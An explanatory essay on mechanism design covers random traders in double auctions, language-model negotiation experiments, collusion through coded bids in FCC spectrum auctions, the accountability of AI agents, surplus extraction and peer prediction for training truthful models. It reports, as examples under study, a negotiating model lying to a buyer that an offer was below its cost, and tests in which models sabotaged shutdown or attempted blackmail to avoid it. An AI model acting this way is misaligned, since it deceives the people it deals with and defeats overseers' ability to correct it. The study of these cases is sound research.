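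The ban still admits traders who are only slightly too poor or too expensive, like the $50 buyer in the original example, but the rule that the highest bid wins limits the damage they do. Suppose a seller with no costs has one unit, which one buyer values at $1 and a large crowd of others value at some smaller amount b. Each buyer bids a random amount up to their own value. Somebody in the crowd will bid almost b, so the crowd wins whenever the $1 buyer bids less than b, which happens with probability b. The market loses 1 − b each time, so the average loss is b(1 − b), which is at most $0.25. The loss stays small because the crowd wins often only when b is high, and then little is lost. Efficiency in this market averages at least 75%, and Sunder reports that letting sellers name prices too raises the minimum to 81%.

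Random traders also need many attempts to trade efficiently. If a buyer with a value of $1 and a seller with no costs each pick a random price between zero and $1, the bid is at least as high as the ask half the time. Average efficiency is therefore 50% with one round, but 99.9% with ten.

Deleting old bids and asks after each trade matters for the same reason, because it makes traders pick new prices. Gode and Sunder described this rule as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated markets of 200 random traders who could not make losses. Average efficiency was 91.0% with the deletion rule and 49.7% without it, when each trader had only one chance to name a price. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* adds that learning greatly improves efficiency if old orders stay in place,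 but slightly reduces it if the market deletes them. How much intelligence traders need to trade efficiently therefore depends on details of the rules that are easy to overlook.

### What the random traders were given

Gode and Sunder also claimed that random traders' prices converge to the theoretical price, but this claim has held up less well. *Zero is Not Enough*, by Cliff and Bruten, showed that the average price can be far from the theoretical one if supply and demand are asymmetric. For example, if ten sellers each have a cost of $50 and only five buyers want a unit, which they each value at $100, competition between the sellers should bring the price down to $50. Random sellers do not compete, so they trade at prices anywhere between $50 and $100. The market is still fully efficient once all five buyers have bought.

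Even when random traders' average price is right, their individual prices vary widely. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, compared the spread of prices within a trading period. The median standard deviation was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with a program that used past bids and asks to estimate which prices others would accept. Stable prices therefore seem to require some learning, but not much.

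Their other objection is more serious for anyone who hopes to rely on rules alone. Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market's discipline. Market organisers can turn away a buyer who doesn't have the money, but they can't turn away a buyer for bidding more than the object is worth to that buyer, because they don't know that value. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that to enforce the ban, organisers would have to question buyers about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it, and a buyer could still lie. The ban is therefore an assumption that traders are rational enough to refuse a loss. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* also finds that the random traders are more rational than economists had believed. Sunder now describes the ban as a weak form of individual rationality, though so weak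 that it is almost indistinguishable from a budget limit.

The critics are right about this. Gode and Sunder could build the ban into their programs because they had assigned the values themselves. The owner of an AI agent can do the same with a spending limit, but only if the owner knows what the purchase is worth. Otherwise the agent itself has to refuse losses, which a language model may not do reliably. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten language models bargain in pairs over a single item. In 270 negotiations between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the model tried 13 times to accept a price that would have left it worse off, although it knew its own value or cost. In 11 of these cases, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. One buyer tried to pay $55 for an item worth $41.40 to it, even though it worked out the loss in its explanation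 and concluded that it should refuse. The experimenters' software blocked all 13 trades.

### What no rule can do

The repaired mechanism in Myerson's example of one buyer and one seller had to block some worthwhile sales to keep both sides honest. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem is general. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object, and the two values can lie anywhere in ranges that overlap. No mechanism can then be incentive compatible, satisfy the participation constraint, need no outside money, and produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

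Vickrey's rule runs a deficit when applied to both sides of a trade. Neither side's report may affect its own price, so the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value. If the buyer's value is $100 and the seller's cost is $20, the buyer pays $20, the seller receives $100, and somebody else has to provide the remaining $80, which is the entire gain from the trade. An entry fee could bring in money, but if the value and the cost can lie anywhere in the same range, a buyer with the lowest value or a seller with the highest cost expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay it. Other payment rules don't help, because every rule that keeps both sides honest and makes them trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost leaves them with the same average gains, apart from fixed fees.

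If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, even the best possible mechanism achieves only 84% of the possible gains from trade. Under that mechanism, the two trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's cost. The loss shrinks as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because each has less influence on the price.

One of the language models' negotiations shows how a worthwhile sale can fail. A copy of Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it $22.40 to a copy of GPT-5.1, which valued it at $26.60. Neither knew the other's figure. The buyer offered $25. In an explanation hidden from the buyer, the seller noted that this would give it a profit of $2.60 but that it should push for more. It told the buyer that $25 was below its cost and asked for $34. The buyer raised its offer to $26, the seller refused,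 and the two lost a joint gain of $4.20.

Two random traders who cannot make losses would have completed this sale if they had been able to keep trying. Such a pair will eventually make any worthwhile sale without outside money. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this impossible for participants who pursue their payoffs, but random traders can do it because they never hold out for a better price. A random buyer with a value of $100 may well bid $90 when the seller would have taken $30.

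A trader in such a market can therefore do better by being less random. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning to find strategies that do better against random traders. The random traders' market is efficient but not in equilibrium. Cleverer traders don't necessarily make it less efficient, since the business students also reached 99% efficiency.

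### When language models know more

Erdogan and colleagues also ran double auctions in which three copies of a model acted as buyers and three as sellers. Unlike Gode and Sunder's traders, each copy had only one attempt, in which it submitted a sealed price. The software matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next-highest bid with the next-lowest ask, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. The rules barred buyers from bidding above their values and sellers from asking less than their costs, and the researchers prompted each copy to maximise its expected payoff.

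In one version, the models had the rankings of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. In another, they also had the exact figures. Over 30 markets, the extra information reduced efficiency for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Model | Efficiency with rankings only | Efficiency with exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
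| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

These models did far better with rankings only than random traders usually do in a single round. With exact figures, Claude Opus 5.5 lost about 30 percentage points, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 lost fewer than two.

The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair it formed had traded, efficiency would have been above 99% for every model. The losses came almost entirely from bids that were too low to meet the asks. When the models knew the exact figures, they all asked for prices further above their costs as sellers, and all except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values as buyers. The losses were greatest in markets where even the least profitable worthwhile trade offered a gain of $35 to $50, which left the most room for bids and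 asks that did not meet.

Traders with full information can still fail to trade because there are several equilibria. This is surprising at first, since failed trades in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem result from private information, and here there was none. Suppose a buyer with a value of $90 faces a seller with a cost of $40, and both know these figures. Both naming the same price is an equilibrium, whether that price is $45, $65 or $85. If the buyer names $45 and the seller names $85, they don't trade and lose a gain of $50. A buyer who knows only the rankings cannot tell how far it can push the seller, which probably makes the buyer more cautious.

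Full disclosure also reduced efficiency when the buyers and sellers were different models rather than copies of one, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points in six pairings. When only one side knew the exact figures, that side took a larger share of the gains with all four models tested, which suggests that the models used the information to claim more for themselves.

Several attempts would probably help, as they help random traders. When GPT-5.1 bargained with itself over a single item and could exchange four messages, full information raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 70% to 93.3%, but the gains were divided much less evenly. With six messages, Grok 4.7's share of deals rose from 80% to 100%, but sellers who made the first offer took 98.7% of the gains. Measuring efficiency alone would have shown the improvement but not the uneven division. The auction results also come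 from models set to low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might raise or lower their prices.

Erdogan and colleagues tried giving the information to a mediator instead, in a game where two agents exchange quantities of two goods. The mediator, another copy of the same model, proposed a trade that maximised the total gain, and each agent could accept or refuse. With a mediator and exact values, the four models tested came close to the maximum. When the agents negotiated directly, they did better with rankings than with exact values. But the experimenters gave the mediator the true values. In a real market it would have to ask the traders, who might lie, as the seller did about its cost of $22.40.

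Gode and Sunder showed that a double auction can work well with traders who don't know what they are doing, provided that they refuse losses and get enough chances to trade. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 could not make losses either, but they missed more than a third of the possible gains from trade by asking for too much. A market that works with incompetent participants may still fail with capable ones, so a designer has to test it with both.

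## Spectrum auctions: the law and money behind the rules

In the double auctions for language models, software blocked every forbidden trade and no buyer could fail to pay. Auctions of radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry mobile phone calls, are the most celebrated use of mechanism design, and they seriously test the assumption of outside enforcement. A government that sells spectrum worth billions of dollars has to collect the money from firms with the lawyers to contest payment.

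### The American design

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio frequencies in the United States. For many years it held hearings to decide which applicant would serve the public best. Congress found the hearings slow and costly and allowed lotteries in 1982, according to the Department of Justice's brief for the FCC, *FCC v. NextWave and Artic Slope v. NextWave*. The lotteries brought windfalls to speculators. In 1993 Congress authorised auctions, and the next year the FCC introduced a format that the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee had designed.

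The auction offers many licences at once, each for one band of frequencies in one region. In every round, firms can bid on any of the licences, and a new bid must beat the standing high bid by a minimum, typically 5% to 15%. The FCC then publishes every bid with the bidder's name. Bidding stays open on all the licences until a round passes with no new bids. A firm that is losing one region can therefore switch to another, and a firm that is unsure what a new technology is worth can learn from what others bid.

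Open bidding tempts bidders to wait and watch, so the FCC added an activity rule, which the Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) describes. Each bidder pays a deposit that entitles it to bid on licences up to a certain total size, measured as bandwidth times population. In every round, it must bid, or already hold the high bid, on licences that make up a set share of that total. If it falls short, its entitlement shrinks for the next round. The required share rises until bidders must use nearly all of their entitlement.

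A bidder may withdraw a high bid, for a penalty. A winner that defaults owes any shortfall when the licence is resold, plus 3%. In May 1996 a company called BDPCS won 17 licences for $873.8 million. The FCC held a $7 million deposit and gave the company a week to raise it to $43.7 million, 5% of its bids. BDPCS defaulted, and according to RCR Wireless News' *FCC Fines BDPCS $67M for PCS Bidding Blunder*, it owed $67.6 million after the resale. The deposit was about a tenth of that, so the FCC had to pursue BDPCS for the rest, even though the company had already failed to make its down payment.

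The format coped with very large sales. One auction, from August 1996 to January 1997, had 153 registered bidders, 1,479 licences and 276 rounds. Next TV's *Court Throws Out FCC Auction Rules* reports that two later FCC auctions raised $14 billion and $19 billion. It is harder to establish whether the licences went to the firms that could use them best, because the FCC, unlike an experimenter, doesn't know what a licence is worth to anyone.

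### Honest bids and tiny payments

New Zealand had already sold spectrum in 1990 under Vickrey's second-price rule, with sealed bids and no minimum price. The economist John McMillan reported that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, while another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The sale raised NZ$36 million, against a forecast of NZ$250 million.

These winners may have bid just as Vickrey's argument recommends, but the price stays low without a serious runner-up. New Zealand needed more competitors or a reserve price, a minimum below which the seller keeps the licence. But to set a good reserve price, the government would have needed some idea of what the licences were worth, the kind of knowledge Vickrey's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

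### Messages in the last three digits

In the American auction of 1996–97, bids ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so the last three digits cost a bidder almost nothing. The FCC had also numbered the 493 regions. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) shows that some firms ended their bids with region numbers to signal to rivals.

USWest and McLeod both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was region 378. McLeod also held the high bid in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. In round 59 USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, using the last three digits to refer to Rochester. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000, $58,000 more than its earlier bid, but bid for Rochester again. USWest then raised its own bid for Rochester and bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa licence on which McLeod held the high bid. McLeod retook Marshalltown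 and gave up Rochester. Such a threat costs the sender nothing if the victim buys its licence back, but the sender may end up with a licence it doesn't want.

Omnipoint also used the withdrawal rule. It was competing with NextWave for the licence for Toledo, Ohio, which was region 444. In round 170 it bid $513,444 and $67,444 for two other licences that mattered to NextWave, then withdrew both bids. In the next round it bid slightly less for each, with amounts that again ended in 444. NextWave outbid it on those two and stopped bidding for Toledo, although the Department of Justice concluded that NextWave would have paid more for Toledo. Neither firm bid for any of the three licences again.

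Cramton and Schwartz found that only six bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. In two of the three frequency bands, these six paid $2.50 per person covered, while everyone else paid $4.34. Prices were not appreciably lower on the licences that a firm had won by signalling. Cramton and Schwartz think this comparison is misleading, because firms signalled where competition was fiercest, and because a firm known to be ready to retaliate can lower prices even where it does not have to carry out the threat. They acknowledge that the evidence is circumstantial, and the true loss of revenue is uncertain.

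The FCC's anti-collusion rule barred bidders from disclosing their strategies to one another. The D.C. Circuit's *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002) shows how little the rule achieved. Mercury and High Plains were competing for Lubbock, Texas (region 264), and both were also bidding for Amarillo (region 013). Mercury bid $1,375,013 for Lubbock and $1,615,264 for Amarillo, so the last three digits of each bid matched the other region's number. High Plains understood, stopped bidding for Lubbock and complained to the FCC while the auction was still running. The FCC later fined Mercury $650,000 but cancelled the fine because Mercury had no clear notice that coded bids broke the rule. The court thought the rule probably did cover them, but it let the decision stand because the FCC itself had not foreseen that firms might collude through their bids, and Mercury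 kept the Lubbock licence.

From the beginning, the FCC had expected to rely mainly on antitrust law. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998) announced suits against Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding nearly two years after the auction, with settlements proposed the same day. Omnipoint paid no damages, because the department judged a trial too costly and risky. It accepted a ten-year ban on bids that identified licences, and had to appoint a compliance officer and warn its staff that violations could lead to conviction for contempt of court. The settlement took back nothing that Omnipoint had gained, and could deter another offence only because the company and its managers expected to take part in future auctions.

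The FCC also changed the rules for later auctions so that bidders had to pick from nine fixed increments, which left no spare digits for coded messages. But the figures from the 1996–97 auction suggest that the digits were not essential, because a bid on a rival's licence is enough of a message if the context is clear. Cramton and Schwartz identified 37 episodes of retaliation in that auction. Firms got the licence they wanted in 12 of the 23 episodes with codes and in 7 of the 14 without them, about half in each case.

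In Germany in 1999, two firms divided spectrum between them without using codes. Paul Klemperer describes an auction of ten blocks in which every new bid had to be at least 10% above the last. The mobile operator Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10% to 18.18 million gives almost exactly 20 million. Its only serious rival, T-Mobil, bid 20 million on the first five blocks and left the others alone. The auction ended after two rounds, with each firm holding half the spectrum at the same low price. A T-Mobil manager said that there had been no agreement but that Mannesmann's first bid was a clear offer. Mannesmann had signalled using only valid bids and the minimum increment, so a ban on codes would not have prevented this. A third strong bidder could have stopped the division by bidding against both.

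### The winner that did not pay

Congress wanted small businesses to have a chance against the large telephone companies, so the FCC reserved some licences for them and let them pay in instalments. NextWave, a company formed to bid for these licences, won 63 of them in 1996 with bids totalling $4.74 billion.

Payment by instalments can make it profitable to bid more than a licence is worth on average. Suppose a licence is equally likely to turn out to be worth $2 billion or nothing, for an average of $1 billion. A firm that must pay whatever happens should stop bidding at $1 billion. Suppose another firm can default and lose only a 10% deposit. If it wins at a price of p billion dollars, its average gain in billions is ½(2 − p) − ½(0.1p), or 1 − 0.55p, so it can profitably bid up to about $1.82 billion. The auction then selects the firm that has least to lose by defaulting. This incentive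 could matter even if NextWave did not plan to default.

The FCC had tried to guard against default. Under the terms described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. NextWave Personal*, NextWave made a down payment, signed notes for the rest and gave the FCC a first claim on the licences, which would be cancelled automatically if NextWave missed a payment. But the licences' value had fallen below $1 billion by the time NextWave received them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *High Court Rebukes FCC in NextWave*. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998, and a bankruptcy court ruled that it could keep the licences for just over $1 billion.

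An appeals court reversed this. It reasoned that the FCC had used a firm's willingness and ability to pay as evidence that the firm would use the spectrum well, so a firm that couldn't pay had not really won. NextWave then offered to pay in full, but the FCC replied that the licences had already been cancelled automatically, and auctioned the spectrum again for $15.85 billion. In January 2003, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that bankruptcy law forbids the FCC to revoke a bankrupt firm's licences for failing to pay on time (UPI, 2003). NextWave kept its licences, and the government lost the billions that the new auction would have brought. In *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of NextWave*, Carlson (2003) described the spectrum as long unused, nearly seven years after the original bids.

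The FCC had written the penalty for default into its regulations, the licences and the contracts, but an older law made for other purposes overrode all three. A designer who works out the participants' best strategies from the auction rules alone will miss those that depend on other laws.

### Who guards the guardians

Hurwicz's theory of enforcement fits these cases well. Since the actual game includes illegal moves, enforcement succeeds if the consequences make those moves less attractive than legal ones. Hurwicz considers it too strict to require this for each participant whatever the others do, because a normally law-abiding person may lose out by obeying when everyone else is cheating. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) proposes a related condition, that people who expect one another to follow the rules have no reason to break them. If the participants are copies of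 one model, they probably share their expectations, so they may all follow the rules or all break them.

Someone has to impose the consequences. Hurwicz takes his title from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. If each guard needs another, the chain never ends. Plato thought the guardians of a city should simply be trustworthy. Hurwicz was more hopeful than Juvenal without relying on virtue alone. He describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials set up a sting. The arrests helped the officials' careers, so self-interest gave them enough reason to act. He also imagines three guards in a circle, where the first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third.

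The FCC was part of something like this circle. High Plains reported Mercury because it wanted the Lubbock licence, the FCC investigated, and a court reviewed the FCC's decision. The FCC also came under pressure while the investigation was open. At least 27 members of Congress contacted it about Mercury's licences, though the FCC's lawyers classed these contacts as permissible enquiries about progress. The circle worked slowly and imperfectly, but its members had different interests and answered to different people. Three copies of one AI model watching each other would lack that advantage, because a weakness that corrupts one is likely to corrupt the others.

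### What an AI agent has to lose

An AI agent bidding in such an auction would have very little at stake by comparison. It owns nothing that a court could seize. Its operator can run a thousand copies of it, or retire it and start an identical one under another name. The law can reach the agent only through its operator. The threat of a fine gives the operator a reason to choose its agents carefully, but that incentive acts on the operator, which still needs some way to make the agents behave.

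In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider what institutions might fill the gap. They start with identity, which states had to create, though people tend to take it for granted. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames so it could tax people, and American firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents have no such system yet.

One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for all its actions. Hadfield and Koh see a difficulty with this, because the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and an instruction like "go make $1 million" leaves much of what the agent will do unspecified. Another option is to treat agents like corporations, which are also artificial, and let them sue and be sued in their own names. Agents would then need their own assets for a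 court to seize. Seizing these would compensate the victim, but it would deter the agent only if the agent's payoff depended on keeping them. A fine on a firm affects its owners and managers because they want money and careers, but we can't assume it would affect a neural network in the same way.

Hadfield and Koh also discuss records of past conduct, which let others avoid an agent that has broken a contract. It is unclear how long a record should last, or whether one accidental breach should exclude an agent for good, and agents might erase or falsify their records. If the record belongs to a single running copy, the operator can escape it by starting another, but if it belongs to the weights, one copy's offence counts against every customer who uses the same model. For some fields, Hadfield and Koh suggest licences like those of lawyers, with required training and tests, and platforms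 that monitor what agents do.

Developers, however, have powers over models that courts lack over firms. They can test an agent in thousands of simulated auctions before it enters a real one, and Hadfield and Koh note that the stakes in such tests can mirror real ones. No court could have put Mercury's managers through the Lubbock auction a thousand times to see when they would threaten a rival. Developers can also retrain a model that cheats, or delete every copy. Hadfield and Koh add that most people dislike work, whereas developers might design an agent's rewards so that it has no incentive to shirk, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary.

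These powers probably matter more than fines for the safety of AI agents. But a developer who uses them is relying on tests and training rather than on the auction's rules. They are also limited by how well the developer understands the model. Hadfield and Koh compare a training reward to a contract that cannot cover every case, and conclude that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is pursuing. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. A model that expects to be punished with retraining has a reason to hide its conduct, much as a firm facing punishment does.

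Developers also need oversight. A regulator can buy a car and test it, but it cannot afford to rebuild a leading AI model, and the developer keeps the data and training methods secret. Hadfield and Koh argue that governments will need access to this information, and warn that companies may manipulate what they share. A developer's interests also don't always match the public's. Hadfield and Koh point out that a company could sell competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high. If Omnipoint and NextWave had both bought their bidding agents from such a company, the company would have profited from their deal over Toledo while also being the overseer best able to see how the agents reached it.

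## Payments that score participants against each other

In New Zealand's second-price sale, some winners paid a tiny fraction of what they had bid. A seller who knew what a licence was worth to the winner could have charged that full value. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) proved that a seller can often earn as much without knowing anyone's value, by making each bidder's payment depend on what the others report. But the result relies heavily on the seller knowing the type space, including exactly what each type of bidder believes about the others.

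### A bet on the other bidder

Suppose two bidders each value an object at either $100 or $40, with equal probability. Their values match with probability 0.8, perhaps because both depend on the same market. A high bidder therefore assigns probability 0.8 to the other being high, and a low bidder assigns it 0.2. In a second-price auction, a high bidder gains $60 if the other is low, or $12 on average. The seller earns $64 on average, although the object is worth an average of $76 to whoever values it most.

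To get the remaining $12, the seller could ask both bidders for their values, sell to the one with the higher report (tossing a coin if the reports are equal), and charge the winner its full reported value. Honest bidders would gain nothing, but a high bidder who claimed to be low would win half the time when the other bidder was low, for an average gain of $6.

The seller can remove this temptation by attaching a bet to each report. The bidder receives k dollars if the other bidder's report matches and pays 4k dollars if it doesn't. An honest bidder expects the reports to match with probability 0.8, so the bet is worth 0.8k − 0.2 × 4k = 0. A liar expects them to match with probability 0.2, so the bet is worth 0.2k − 0.8 × 4k = −3k. If k is $3, a high bidder who claims to be low gains $6 in the auction but loses $9 on the bet, so honesty is better. The seller's revenue averages $76.

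Cremer and McLean also show when this works with dominant strategies. In this example, the seller can run a second-price auction and add an entry fee that depends on the other bidder's report. Each bidder pays $16 if the other reports high and receives $4 if the other reports low. Bidders' own reports don't affect their fees, so reporting truthfully is still a dominant strategy. The fee averages $12 for a high bidder and nothing for a low one, which is what each expects to gain from the auction.

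With more than two types, suitable bets don't always exist. Suppose a medium bidder's belief about the other bidder is halfway between the high and low bidders' beliefs. If a bet has an expected value of zero for the medium bidder, its expected values for the high and low bidders must average zero, so at least one of them can take it without expecting a loss and won't be deterred. In general, suitable bets exist for every type only if no type's belief is a weighted average of other types' beliefs.

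Many economists were uncomfortable with the result because it implies that private information is worth almost nothing to its owner. Neeman (2004) notes in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* that the same reasoning applies to taxation, regulation and bargaining. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny, who extended the result, wrote that it cast doubt on mechanism design as a model of real institutions.

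### When the seller is slightly wrong

Suppose the bidders know that their values match with probability 0.7, but the seller still believes it is 0.8. An honest bidder's bet is now worth 0.7k − 0.3 × 4k = −0.5k. The table shows a high bidder's average combined result from the auction and the bet when the other bidder is honest.

| k | Reports honestly | Claims to be low |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | loses $1.50 | gains $1.50 |
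| $10 | loses $5 | loses $16 |
| $100 | loses $50 | loses $241 |

Because the seller is mistaken about beliefs, a bidder does better by lying when k is small. When k is large, honesty is better than lying, but an honest bidder loses so much that it would rather stay out.

Weaker correlation makes the problem much worse. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* that, in theory, even an arbitrarily small correlation can let the seller take everything. But if the bidders' values matched with probability 0.51, k would have to be at least $360, and a bidder whose report didn't match would pay about $375 for an object worth at most $100. An error of one percentage point would cost an honest bidder more than $7 on average, compared with 15 cents in the original example, where k was $3.

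Few bidders would accept such bets. Neeman recounts that Cremer and McLean doubted their result would hold if bidders disliked risk or could not pay large losses, and that Jacques Robert later confirmed this for weakly correlated values. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that collusion also defeats the scheme when correlation is weak. In the example with $360 bets, two bidders who always report "low" each collect $360, so the seller pays out $720 and receives $40 for the object. This is an equilibrium even without an agreement, because if one bidder always reports "low", the other's best reply is to do the same.

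### Bidders with the same beliefs

Neeman found that, even without risk aversion, spending limits or collusion, the scheme relies on an unstated assumption that bidders with different values also hold different beliefs about each other. The seller learns only a bidder's beliefs from the bets, and infers the bidder's value from those beliefs. Suppose a third type values the object at $40 but shares the $100 bidder's beliefs, perhaps because it has seen the same market forecast but has higher costs. No bet on the other bidder's report can separate these two types. If the seller charges both $100, the $40 bidder won't buy, and if it charges both $40, the $100 bidder keeps $60.

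Neeman's example is a public good that people pay for voluntarily. When people's beliefs don't reveal how much they want the good, some can enjoy it while leaving others to pay. As the group grows, the probability that the good is provided falls to zero, even when it would be worth the cost.

In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) argue that a participant's beliefs rarely reveal its preferences once the designer allows for enough uncertainty. If a designer is unsure which of two models is right, and beliefs fail to reveal preferences in one of them, they also fail to do so in the combined model. They apply this result to the universal type space, which Mertens and Zamir constructed in 1985. A type in this space specifies a participant's preferences, its beliefs about the others' preferences, its beliefs about their beliefs,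 and so on without end. The space contains every smaller model, including the two-bidder model, which in effect assumes that everybody knows what a high bidder believes.

Other economists reached the opposite conclusion. *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction* (Chen and Xiong, 2013) showed that full extraction is typical in the universal type space, under a topological definition of "typical". *The generic possibility of full surplus extraction* (Gizatulina and Hellwig, 2017) also found it typical in large type spaces. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) considered a designer who knows only a range of possible beliefs for each type, and found full extraction neither typical nor untypical. Even if suitable bets almost always exist, the designer has to know the beliefs to find them, so the dispute matters less in practice than it may seem.

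### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson wrote that progress in game theory depends on repeatedly reducing how much common knowledge an analysis requires. Economists call this the Wilson doctrine. It implies that a good mechanism should work even if the participants and the designer don't agree on the fine details of what the participants believe.

In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris made the doctrine precise by asking which goals a designer can achieve whatever the participants believe about one another. A goal qualifies if honesty would still be each participant's best choice after learning all the others' types, provided that the others are honest. Economists call this ex post implementation. Bergemann and Morris proved that this condition is also necessary if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of types,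 or can set payments freely. In other cases, for example when the payments have to balance, a designer can sometimes achieve a goal that doesn't meet the condition.

If bidders know their own values, ex post implementation requires truthful bidding to be a dominant strategy. This requirement brings the seller back to Vickrey's auction, which earns an average of $64 in the example instead of $76. In return, the seller no longer has to know whether the bidders' values match with probability 0.8 or 0.7.

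### Paying for opinions that nobody can check

The same kind of bet can encourage honesty when there is nothing to sell. Suppose a website asks buyers whether a product worked and has no way to check their answers. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a method they called peer prediction, which pays each reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's report.

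The method relies on a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest average score when they state their true probabilities. One such rule, the quadratic score, is twice the probability assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities. Suppose two reviewers' experiences match with probability 0.8. When one reports "good", the website forecasts an 80% chance that the other will say "good" and a 20% chance of "bad". The first reviewer scores 0.92 if the other says "good" and −0.28 if "bad". After a good experience, an honest report averages 0.68 and a false one averages −0.04.

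However, if both reviewers always say "good", each scores 0.92 every time. This is also an equilibrium, and it gives them a higher score than honesty does, even though their reports contain no information. The website also has to know the 0.8 in advance, as the seller did.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes the need to know that number. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted. Suppose 30% say they have shoplifted, and the typical prediction was 20%. "Yes" then scores log(30/20), or about 0.41, and "no" scores log(70/80), or about −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. People tend to treat their own experience as evidence about others, so those who have shoplifted expect "yes" to be more common than the rest predict, which makes an honest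 answer the best choice.

Prelec's theorem requires many respondents with a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Uninformative equilibria remain, but they no longer pay better than honesty. If everybody says "no" and predicts that everybody will, the answer is no more common than predicted and scores log(1), which is zero. However, if everybody swaps "yes" and "no" in both answers and predictions, they score exactly as much as honest respondents would, because the payments depend on how much information the answers carry, and consistently swapped answers carry as much as honest ones.

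### Language models scored by their peers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's exact answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then with it. The source's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. A source answer that doubles the probability therefore scores log 2, or about 0.69, and an irrelevant one scores about zero. The expert's prompt describes the two models as students called Alice and Bob, and includes three earlier questions with both students' answers.

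Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. They call the shared prior unrealistic and add a second theorem for models with different priors. In that case, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts and their priors are drawn independently from the same population. Neither theorem covers collusion.

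The researchers tested the method on models with between 135 million and 405 billion weights, using 37,079 questions from 85 fields. In the main training experiment, they first damaged Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they took answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had told to deceive, and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy without using the correct answers. Training on grades from a judge model with 7 billion weights worked less well, although the judge was about 50 times larger than the 135-million-weight expert.

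Small experts also did well at detecting deception. Judges did worse than random guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source stands out more. The pattern also held for a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

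The table shows how closely the scores tracked whether an answer was correct, on a scale from −1 to 1. Such figures tend to be low when each answer is either right or wrong. The participants were models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights.

| Weights in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
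| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

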